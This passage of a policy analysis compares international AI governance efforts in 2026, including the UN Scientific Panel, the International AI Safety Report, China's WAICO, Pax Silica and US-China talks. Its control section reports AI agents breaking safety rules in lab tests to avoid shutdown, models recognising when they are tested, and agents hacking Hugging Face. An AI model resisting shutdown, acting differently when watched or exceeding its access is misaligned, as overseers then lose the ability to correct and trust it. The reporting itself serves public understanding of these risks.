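The General Assembly usually approves such lists without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote.

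The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The representative argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

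This is a weak argument against the Panel, because the Panel reviews research and cannot regulate anything. It makes more sense as an objection to what the Panel's findings might lead to. Six months earlier, however, the United States had allowed the resolution creating the Panel to pass by consensus.

Ukraine's objection was much narrower. It supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member. Ukraine said this member had close links to Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and it saw a possible conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, it could not reject one candidate and accept the other 39.

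Supporters mostly argued that countries need a shared source of evidence. Guterres said the Panel would let all governments take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). This is the best argument for the Panel, because most governments have nothing like the American and British institutes that can test frontier models. They must rely on what companies and richer countries tell them.

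Some supporters also had requests. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain asked the members to agree on how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish these procedures.

### What the two reports found

The Safety Report uses evidence published before December 2025. The Panel's figures run to May 2026, so some differences between the reports reflect five or six months of progress in AI.

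| Question | Safety Report, February 2026 | Scientific Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is AI? | AI agents can reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier | The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can do has doubled every four to seven months |
| Can people control autonomous systems? | Current systems are not capable enough to escape control for good, but they are improving in relevant areas | Reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking |
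| Who has the computing power? | No chapter on the subject | The United States has 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15% |

#### Capabilities

The two reports agree that AI is improving quickly but unevenly, and their figures on software tasks are compatible. The length of the tasks grew from less than ten minutes to half an hour in a year, so it more than tripled, which is a doubling time of about seven and a half months or less.

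The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. It puts the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, at 19% in January 2025 and 88% in 2026. The Panel warns that such scores can mislead, because the answers may have been in a model's training data or the model may detect that it is being tested.

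Bengio and colleagues are more cautious than the Panel about predicting the pace of AI progress. They think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically by 2030. The Panel found no slowdown and thought progress might be accelerating.

The two reports also give different numbers of users. The Safety Report says at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, while the Panel says more than a billion use conversational AI. Adoption grew between the two reports, but they may also have counted different products.

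#### Control

The reports seem to differ most on the control of autonomous systems. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems "lack the capabilities" to cause a loss of control. The Panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. It adds that some agents have already violated instructions, including in laboratory tests where systems broke safety rules to avoid being shut down.

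These statements can both be true, because an agent can disobey an instruction without being able to resist people who try to stop it. The reports also agree that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which is a more immediate problem. If a model behaves well only during tests, its dangerous abilities could be hard to find before release.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further in September, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), described three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: an AI system with a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it to do so. Bengio said all three had occurred together in a real system.

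Part of the difference between the Safety Report and the brief is a matter of definition:

- In the Safety Report, a system has escaped control when nobody controls it and there is "no clear path to regaining control".
- In the Panel's brief, people have lost control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

The Panel's definition of loss of control is easier to meet because it does not require the loss to be lasting. A government that reads both documents could therefore overestimate how much the scientists had changed their minds. But the Hugging Face incident was also new evidence, and it showed that the concern was not limited to laboratory experiments. The brief concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents, but it does not predict a severe loss of control.

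#### Computing power

The Panel covers the concentration of computing power in detail. Besides the American and Chinese shares, it reports that the rest of the world has only 10% of the capacity of the largest known clusters. These figures exclude any secret clusters. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. Private companies made 91% of notable models.

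Parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. At several steps, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. Examples are Nvidia in the design of AI chips and the Dutch company ASML in the machines that make the most advanced ones. The Panel fears that this concentration could let companies charge high prices, weaken democratic accountability and leave other countries dependent on systems they cannot inspect.

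The Safety Report has much less on this. It notes that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. It also estimates that in some countries more than half the population uses AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than 10% does. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the edition covers the concentration of power, but no chapter or section heading mentions it.

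The difference is partly deliberate. Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI, dropping topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN Panel. The Panel's report has much more on children's safety and farming, while the Safety Report has more on company safety practices and technical safeguards.

### Do the reports confirm each other?

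The two international groups of experts did not work independently, so their similar conclusions are weaker confirmation than they would otherwise be.

The Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report on several important points, including AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the warning that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may choose poor rules if they act early but may act too late if they wait for proof.

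Besides Bengio, the people involved in both reports included Panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who were senior advisers to the Safety Report.

None of this makes the findings wrong. Both groups summarise existing research, and only a few organisations have the access and money to test the most capable models. But a flaw in a widely used test will probably affect both reports. Agreement between them mainly shows that a wider group of experts, from more countries, found the Safety Report's evidence convincing.

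### Why neither report recommends policies

The Panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Safety Report has a similar rule.

When the Panel launched its report, a journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to check new models before release, since the United States had only just lifted its suspension of two Anthropic models. Bengio replied that the Panel's role was not to make recommendations, and that doing so would make its work "very politicized", according to the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. Ressa said this restriction made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

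Their reasoning is sound because scientists can establish whether a model helps people find weaknesses in software, but whether a government should restrict it also depends on values and interests. If the Panel had backed an international testing body, the United States could have cited this as proof that the Panel wanted to regulate AI. The drawback is that governments can praise the report without responding to its warnings.

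However, the Panel did not follow its rule strictly. It writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It also suggests that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres "may help" poorer countries, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI companies. These suggestions are mild, but a reader who distrusts the UN will notice that a UN panel sees a larger role for the UN.

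### Is the Panel independent?

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that it did not show how the Panel secures its independence from companies and governments. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that outsiders had to take this independence on trust, though they did not accuse the Panel of being captured. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the Panel.

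Several of their points concern money and personal interests. The Panel named its donors but did not disclose how much each gave, in what form or on what conditions. It also did not publish its members' declarations of interests. The Omidyar Network Fund, the only private donor, gets its wealth from the technology sector. It has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism.

Members' jobs raise similar questions. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Oweke notes that governments widely agreed that the Panel needed to be protected from such companies. There is a case for including people who know how companies build AI, but readers need to know when a member is helping to assess their employer's products.

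Tucker and colleagues also criticised the Panel's methods:

- **Disagreement.** The Panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreement, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and does not explain where members differed.
- **Evidence.** It warns about companies that assess their own models, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.
- **Priorities.** It does not explain why it gave so much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are also research interests of some of its best-known members.

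The criticism about disagreement is largely fair. Ressa told journalists that the report was "the minimum we all agree on", so readers cannot tell whether most members wanted a stronger warning or only a few did. The Panel does show where outside researchers disagree. On jobs, for instance, it cites American data showing a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect.

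The Panel's reliance on evidence from companies is a problem, but one that is hard to avoid. Its section on Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at finding weaknesses in software, cites Anthropic and Mozilla, which used the model to check its Firefox browser. Few outsiders could have tested the model. The Panel could still have told readers more clearly which results came from a company with an interest in them.

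The complaint about priorities is less convincing, because the Panel devotes chapters to the economy, human rights, and culture and child safety, and discusses the many languages in which AI performs poorly. But the Panel has published no method for choosing topics, so it cannot easily answer the charge that members' interests shaped the report.

### How the UN has responded

The UN's published rules address some of these concerns. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and they may not take instructions from a government. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The United Nations University staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on the content.

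These rules are useful, but Tucker and colleagues wanted stricter ones. They asked the Panel to publish every member's interests and create a committee that could exclude members from work where they have a conflict of interest. They also wanted the Panel firmly separated from the UN's digital technology office, which coordinates the secretariat and has policy aims of its own. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted that office to run the secretariat alone, and staff from other UN bodies do take part.

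Pressure grew in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after an investigation into the Panel's links with donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A conflict of interest does not prove bias, and the Panel had not been lenient towards OpenAI in its brief on the Hugging Face incident, published four days earlier, which found that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected. Publishing the declarations would let outsiders judge for themselves.

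The Safety Report is open to some of the same questions. One government provides much of its staff, AI companies review its drafts, and its chair has the final say. Bengio heads both projects, which makes them easier to coordinate but also gives one scientist unusual influence over what governments read about AI.

### What the climate panel does differently

When the UK government wrote the Safety Report's principles, it drew on the practices of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the obvious model for a scientific body that advises governments. But governments have a much larger role in the IPCC than in the Safety Report. They help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence.

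This process gives governments a chance to soften findings they dislike. It also makes the result harder to disown, because a government that has approved each line cannot easily claim that the scientists went beyond their mandate. The United States never approved the UN Panel's findings on AI, so it can easily dismiss them.

Line-by-line approval would probably be too slow for AI. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, according to Oweke, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The UN Panel produced its preliminary report about four months after its first meeting, and Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. That speed helped make the report useful in Geneva but left little time for outside review.

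During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution left the Panel to write most of its own procedures. IPCC authors disclose their interests confidentially, and a standing committee reviews them. The Panel could adopt this stricter system without adopting the IPCC's approval process.

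### What comes next

The Panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) and should present it at the Global Dialogue's New York session in May. The members' terms run until February 2029, so they should be able to produce at least two full reports before the Assembly has to appoint members again.

The Panel can also publish thematic briefs whenever it considers a subject urgent. Possible topics include AI's environmental effects, child safety and how well governance measures work. A brief on governance measures could be especially useful to the 2027 negotiations, because the Panel found more than 40 types of measure but little evidence of how well they worked.

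The Safety Report's future is less settled. No permanent host had been chosen when Britain published the first full edition in January 2025, and the British institute was still helping to run it a year later. The three versions so far appeared shortly before the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. If the pattern continues, the next one will come out before the Geneva summit in June 2027, weeks after the Panel presents its report in New York.

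## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and other routes outside the forums

Governments dissatisfied with the existing forums can start their own, as China has done with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States leads Pax Silica, a looser group on supply chains. The two governments also discuss AI directly. In November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI went outside the forums to put forward ideas for slowing or limiting frontier AI.

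### From proposal to treaty in a year

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Li warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. In November 2025, President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions, as Tanner and colleagues note. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

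China went from a speech to a signed treaty in less than a year. The UN took almost two years to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first Global Dialogue, but it had to satisfy 193 governments, while China needed only those that wanted to join.

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists more practical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making AI systems interoperable and supporting open-source software.

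Neither account mentions any AI rules that members would have to follow. They also leave out WAICO's organs, its voting rules and the number of ratifications it needs. The voting rules will determine how far the other members can overrule China, which founded and hosts the organisation.

China presents WAICO as compatible with the UN, and the ministry emphasises in its account that the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Secretary-General António Guterres showed goodwill by attending the signing, but WAICO is outside the UN system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), so the General Assembly cannot give it instructions.

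### Who signed and who stayed away

Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian government's newspaper, named all 29 original signatories. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signatories by the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
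| Asia (15) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus (4) | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |

That makes 37. By November, China's foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, so another government had presumably signed by then.

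None of the 37 signatories belongs to the OECD. The United States, Britain, Japan, India and every EU country are absent from the list. Many governments attended the Shanghai conference without signing. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

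Ten of WAICO's 29 original signatories were African, although experts at a discussion a week after the signing, which Tanner and colleagues later summarised, thought it had few African participants. The number of African signatories has since risen to 13, whereas GPAI has one African member. South Africa and Pakistan, which were missing from the New Delhi declaration, signed in Shanghai.

### Ratification

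The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement in a one-sentence decision on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was the first country to ratify it and would work to get the organisation running, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian state news service Vesti. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, but Russia's foreign ministry still had to notify China's government. China calls all 38 countries founding members, although signing a treaty subject to ratification does not by itself make a country a party to it.

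### What members might gain

The Chinese newspaper Economic Daily argues that AI governance lags behind the technology, is badly fragmented and gives developing countries too little say. The last complaint is fair, since the UN's advisory body found that most countries had no part in the main efforts outside the UN. But fragmentation is an odd reason to found another organisation, which could add to the problem.

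Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. If China divided them equally among the more than 130 countries in the Group of 77, each would get about eight places a year. That could help a small ministry, but it would not train enough people to build a national AI industry. China's economic planning agency also published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security governance.

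Other members have their own reasons for joining. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that taking part would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets.

Experts in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and one suggestion was that China had done more for other countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. This is a fair judgement of what WAICO has published so far, but an organisation with a treaty and a headquarters can take on work later more easily than a summit series that has neither.

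### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The State Department coordinates it. Members sign a non-binding declaration that encourages them to cooperate on the most important parts of the technology supply chain.

Ten members joined at or around the group's second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and the others were Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, the EU and Kazakhstan. This brought the total to 24, including India, which had joined in February. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, and more than 12 affiliated countries also took part.

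The summit also produced a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. Tanner and colleagues say it supports a "pro-growth approach to AI". The statement has more signatories than Pax Silica has members. Signing a general statement is easier than joining a group whose main purpose is to reorganise trade in chips and minerals.

Pax Silica's first funded project is a digital platform to verify where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speed up their shipment. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, using money originally set aside under an American semiconductor law. A pilot will begin with Panama's ports and customs authorities, and other members could join if it works.

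Several of the experts questioned what else Pax Silica has to offer, since it has no public framework or roadmap. They also thought its funding was small for its ambitions, though it may get more. After the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Secure chip supplies would not protect them from another such delay.

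### Do the two groups deepen a split?

Several of the experts feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would together encourage governments to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. The membership lists partly support this fear. The United States and China each lead one group and are absent from the other, and the EU and several of its largest economies are on the American side.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI at the OECD and have also signed up to WAICO. These governments seem to want whatever help they can get from each side. Companies behave similarly. Tanner and colleagues report that several are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable, or are combining the two.

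Each group can arguably also do something the universal forums cannot. A system for tracking chips needs cooperation from ports, customs offices and manufacturers, and the United States is very unlikely to design one with China taking part. China can direct WAICO towards what its state broadcaster, CGTN, describes as the "calls of the Global South" without first negotiating with Washington. The Global Dialogue can discuss both subjects, but it has no budget of its own to build a platform or train officials.

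This case is stronger for Pax Silica's supply chains than for WAICO's technical standards. People can attend a training programme run from Shanghai and another in Geneva. But if WAICO's members adopted their own standards for AI agents, companies might have to build different versions of the same product. The experts thought the United States and China might split on standards for agents, so separate standards would be a better sign of a lasting division than the number of countries in each group.

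### The United States and China talk directly

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No second round took place after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

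When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two sides would set up a protocol so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Both governments want to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, and they can discuss that more easily than limits on their own actions.

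After another summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Most public information about those talks comes from each side's statements afterwards.

| Occasion | Subject | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Launch of a government dialogue on AI | Confirmed by China's foreign ministry; Trump spoke of possible joint work on guardrails |
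| Summit of September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | American announcement |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Need for some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, without details |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in all military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks; in no written statement released after the talks |

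*The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports Trump's remarks and China's account. Voice of America reported Bessent's claim in November and noted that it was not in the written statements.

Bessent's version is the most important and has the least support. If accurate, it would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to every military use of AI, a subject excluded from the UN's Global Dialogue. But "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to setting a general objective, and neither government has published this version, so neither army can be held to it.

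A Fudan University analysis published in late May suggests judging the two sides by what happens to trade in advanced chips. Around the time of the Beijing visit, the United States reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The conditions included giving the US government a share of the revenue and sending the chips through the United States for testing. Nvidia had not delivered any of these chips when the analysis was published.

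Chip sales are easier to verify than statements about guardrails, but as a test they suit China. The White House accuses China-based groups of using the output of American models on an industrial scale to train their own, and American officials could equally ask whether Chinese companies had stopped doing so.

The direct channel could still help the larger forums. The experts who discussed the summer's summits doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open models. The two countries also have some common vocabulary, since risk categories from the International AI Safety Report appear in Chinese AI law.

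### Companies propose limits of their own

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for a more controlled pace of AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

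OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Agreeing on shared limits would address a weakness of the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds.

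The companies do not yet agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could keep its perplexity score within a limit while making the model more powerful through other kinds of training.

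No forum had publicly taken up either company's ideas by early December, when they were days old. The next Global Dialogue and AI summit are not until May and June 2027. The international network of testing institutes could examine the proposed measure sooner, since it already compares ways to measure AI models. But the network could not make a company stop at a limit, and an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would not bind their American or Chinese competitors.

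## Participation, agenda-setting and accountability compared

The forums differ more in who takes part and who sets the agenda than in what happens to those who ignore their texts. The last four columns of the table show how each forum does on the four accountability tests: whether there is a clear standard, whether anyone reports against it, whether an official body can question the report, and whether failing to meet the standard has a consequence.

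| Output | Who takes part | Who sets the agenda | Clear standard | Reports | Questions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 47 adherents in January 2026 | OECD members and secretariat | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| UNESCO recommendation | All UNESCO members | Members, working from an expert draft | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Summit declarations | 10 to 89 countries, depending on the text | Host government | No | No | No | No |
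| Seoul company commitments | 20 companies | Britain and South Korea, probably with the companies | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Hiroshima code and reporting framework | 44 organisations by late November 2026 | G7, then the OECD | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| UN Global Dialogue | 163 delegations | Two co-chairs, within a negotiated mandate | No | No | No | No |
| Scientific Panel and International AI Safety Report | Scientists | The scientists, within a fixed remit | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
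| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, by China's count | Mainly China so far | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

### The 118 countries that had joined nothing

For its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN advisory body checked which of the 193 member states had joined seven non-UN AI governance initiatives. The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. Most of the remaining 68 had joined only one or two.

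The seven efforts were the OECD principles, the G20's copy of them, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention, a GPAI ministerial declaration, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. A country counted only if it had itself endorsed the text, so belonging to the EU or the African Union was not enough.

The 118 states were spread very unevenly across regions. They included 48 of Africa's 54 states, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. They included only one of the 23 East European states and none of the 29 in the group of Western and other states.

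The choice of efforts makes the total look worse. The advisory body left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's recommendation and the General Assembly's two resolutions of 2024, and nearly every country took part in those. Two of the seven efforts it counted came from groups that most countries cannot join. The figure of 118 therefore measures exclusion from texts that smaller groups wrote, which is a real problem but a narrower one than exclusion from all international work on AI.

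Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* objects that it makes sense for the G7 countries to have taken the lead, since AI has advanced most there. The advisory body's own slides on *Governing AI for Humanity* lend this some support, showing that only nine of the 118 countries were among the top 60 in AI. The objection works well for frontier safety, where a few countries have most of the companies and expertise, but less well for general principles on how AI should be used in hospitals and police forces, which every country has.

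### How much have New Delhi and Geneva changed?

Comparing the New Delhi endorsers with the members of the seven efforts suggests that about 29 of the 118 countries outside all seven endorsed the declaration, including Bangladesh, Bolivia, Ethiopia and Fiji. Africa is still the largest gap, with only 12 of its 54 states on the list of endorsers from the Embassy of India, Belgrade.

The Global Dialogue reached many more of the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven efforts. CADE reports that 163 delegations came to Geneva. Even if these included all 75 countries that had joined at least one effort, about 88 must have come from the 118. The number could be slightly lower if the total includes observers that are not UN members, or higher if some of the 75 stayed away.

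These figures are not directly comparable, because sending a delegation to a two-day meeting is much easier than endorsing a text. Attendance is also uncertain. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs cited 2,200 participants from over 100 countries just after the session, but the co-chairs' later summary lists more than 3,000 participants. On any of these figures, the Geneva meeting brought in governments that had been absent from most earlier efforts.

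### What a seat is worth

When the Dialogue opened, Secretary-General António Guterres said it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). How much a government can take part depends on whether it can afford to send people, how many it sends and how long they can speak.

Travel costs probably kept some countries away. The Global Network Initiative reports that co-chair Rein Tammsaar acknowledged criticism that the Dialogue had not accommodated all member states, and mentioned efforts to pay for people who could not otherwise travel. At a meeting in February, governments had already called for hybrid formats that would let officials take part from their capitals, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

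The UN also scheduled the Dialogue for the same week as AI for Good and a forum on the information society, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. That saves a poor country two airfares. But a lone diplomat has to choose between events that a large delegation can divide up, and the attendance figures don't show this difference because they count each delegation once, whatever its size.

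Speaking time was short for every delegation. If all 163 had spoken for three minutes each, their statements would have taken more than eight hours of a two-day meeting. A formal right to speak therefore gives a government less influence than the chance to shape a draft beforehand, and this again favours governments with staff to spare.

The Dialogue's formal rules treated companies and civil society alike. Both needed accreditation, and nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The UN also planned for each thematic discussion to have one chair from a government and one from outside government (CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*).

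Companies have better access elsewhere. The heads of several AI companies had lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian, and company representatives hold 27 of the 44 seats on the ITU's new commission. Civil society has no comparable access. When 180 people met in Geneva the day after the Dialogue to discuss what should follow it, 70 came from civil society but only 19 from governments and 17 from industry, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

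Participants at that meeting complained that they could not tell how their contributions affected the results, and asked for clearer criteria for selecting who takes part. Attendees are likely to want more influence, but this request is modest. The co-chairs could meet much of it by publishing which proposals they took up and why they rejected others.

### Who sets the agenda, and who can block an item

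The host of an AI summit has the most freedom, though other governments can comment on drafts. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that EU delegations received a revised version of the New Delhi text, with the number of countries still blank. The document was restricted, so outsiders could not easily comment on it.

No government can force a summit host to include a subject, and a government that objects to one can only threaten not to sign. The strength of that threat depends on the host. France accepted a Paris statement that the United States and Britain did not sign. India delayed its declaration to collect more signatures, which suggests that a reluctant government had more bargaining power in New Delhi than in Paris.

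At the OECD, the secretariat writes most first drafts, and officials who work on a subject for years can strongly influence how governments see it. Any member government can block a recommendation, but non-member adherents cannot. Voluntary contributions probably give richer members more influence, because a government that pays for a project can get its preferred subject studied sooner.

The UN co-chairs had much less choice of topics. They could combine and reorder the General Assembly's seven topics but could not properly drop human rights or add autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations Foundation, more than 40 countries took part in their early consultations, only about a fifth of the membership. Some participants warned against drifting from the mandate. Aneja and Gupta see the appointment of ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs as an effort to move away from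 the Western countries that usually dominate these forums.

No government could veto the co-chairs' summary. Blocking an outcome will be easier in 2027, when governments have to agree on common understandings, though the Assembly can vote if consensus fails.

### The accountability scores explained

#### A clear standard

- **OECD AI Principles: no.** Most of the wording is too general for an outsider to check.
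- **UNESCO recommendation: partly.** An outsider can often tell whether a government uses social scoring, but most other provisions are vague.
- **Summit declarations: no.** They mostly state aims, and the New Delhi text contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported.
- **Seoul commitments: partly.** The deadline for publishing a framework was clear, but each company chooses its own risk thresholds.
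- **Hiroshima code: partly.** The code is general, but the questionnaire turns it into specific questions.
- **Global Dialogue: no.** Governments have not adopted any standard there.

#### Reports

- **OECD AI Principles: partly.** The OECD asks governments about their policies, but many adherents leave questions unanswered.
- **UNESCO recommendation: yes.** Members have a legal duty to report.
- **Summit declarations: no.** Governments do not report on what they did after endorsing one.
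- **Seoul commitments: partly.** Twelve of the 20 companies published a safety framework.
- **Hiroshima code: yes.** Organisations that take part publish their answers, though they can stop whenever they like.
- **Global Dialogue: no.** Governments describe their policies in speeches but do not measure them against a common standard.

#### Questions from an official body

- **OECD AI Principles: partly.** OECD staff compare countries in studies and an index, but governments do not have to answer criticism.
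- **UNESCO recommendation: no.** UNESCO has no body that examines members about their reports.
- **Summit declarations: no.** There are no reports to examine.
- **Seoul commitments: no.** Journalists and politicians questioned Google because no official body had that job.
- **Hiroshima code: no.** OECD staff check that a report is complete but not that it is true.
- **Global Dialogue: no.** Participants can respond to a speech, but the minister who gave it does not have to reply.

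#### Consequences

- **OECD AI Principles: no.** An adherent can ignore them without a penalty or a formal finding against it.
- **UNESCO recommendation: no.** A member keeps its vote and its seat even if it never reports.
- **Summit declarations: no.** The next host can invite a government whatever it did about the last text.
- **Seoul commitments: no.** A company remains a signatory after breaking its promise.
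- **Hiroshima code: partly.** The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants, but nobody has the job of looking for false statements.
- **Global Dialogue: no.** Governments make no commitments there that they could break.

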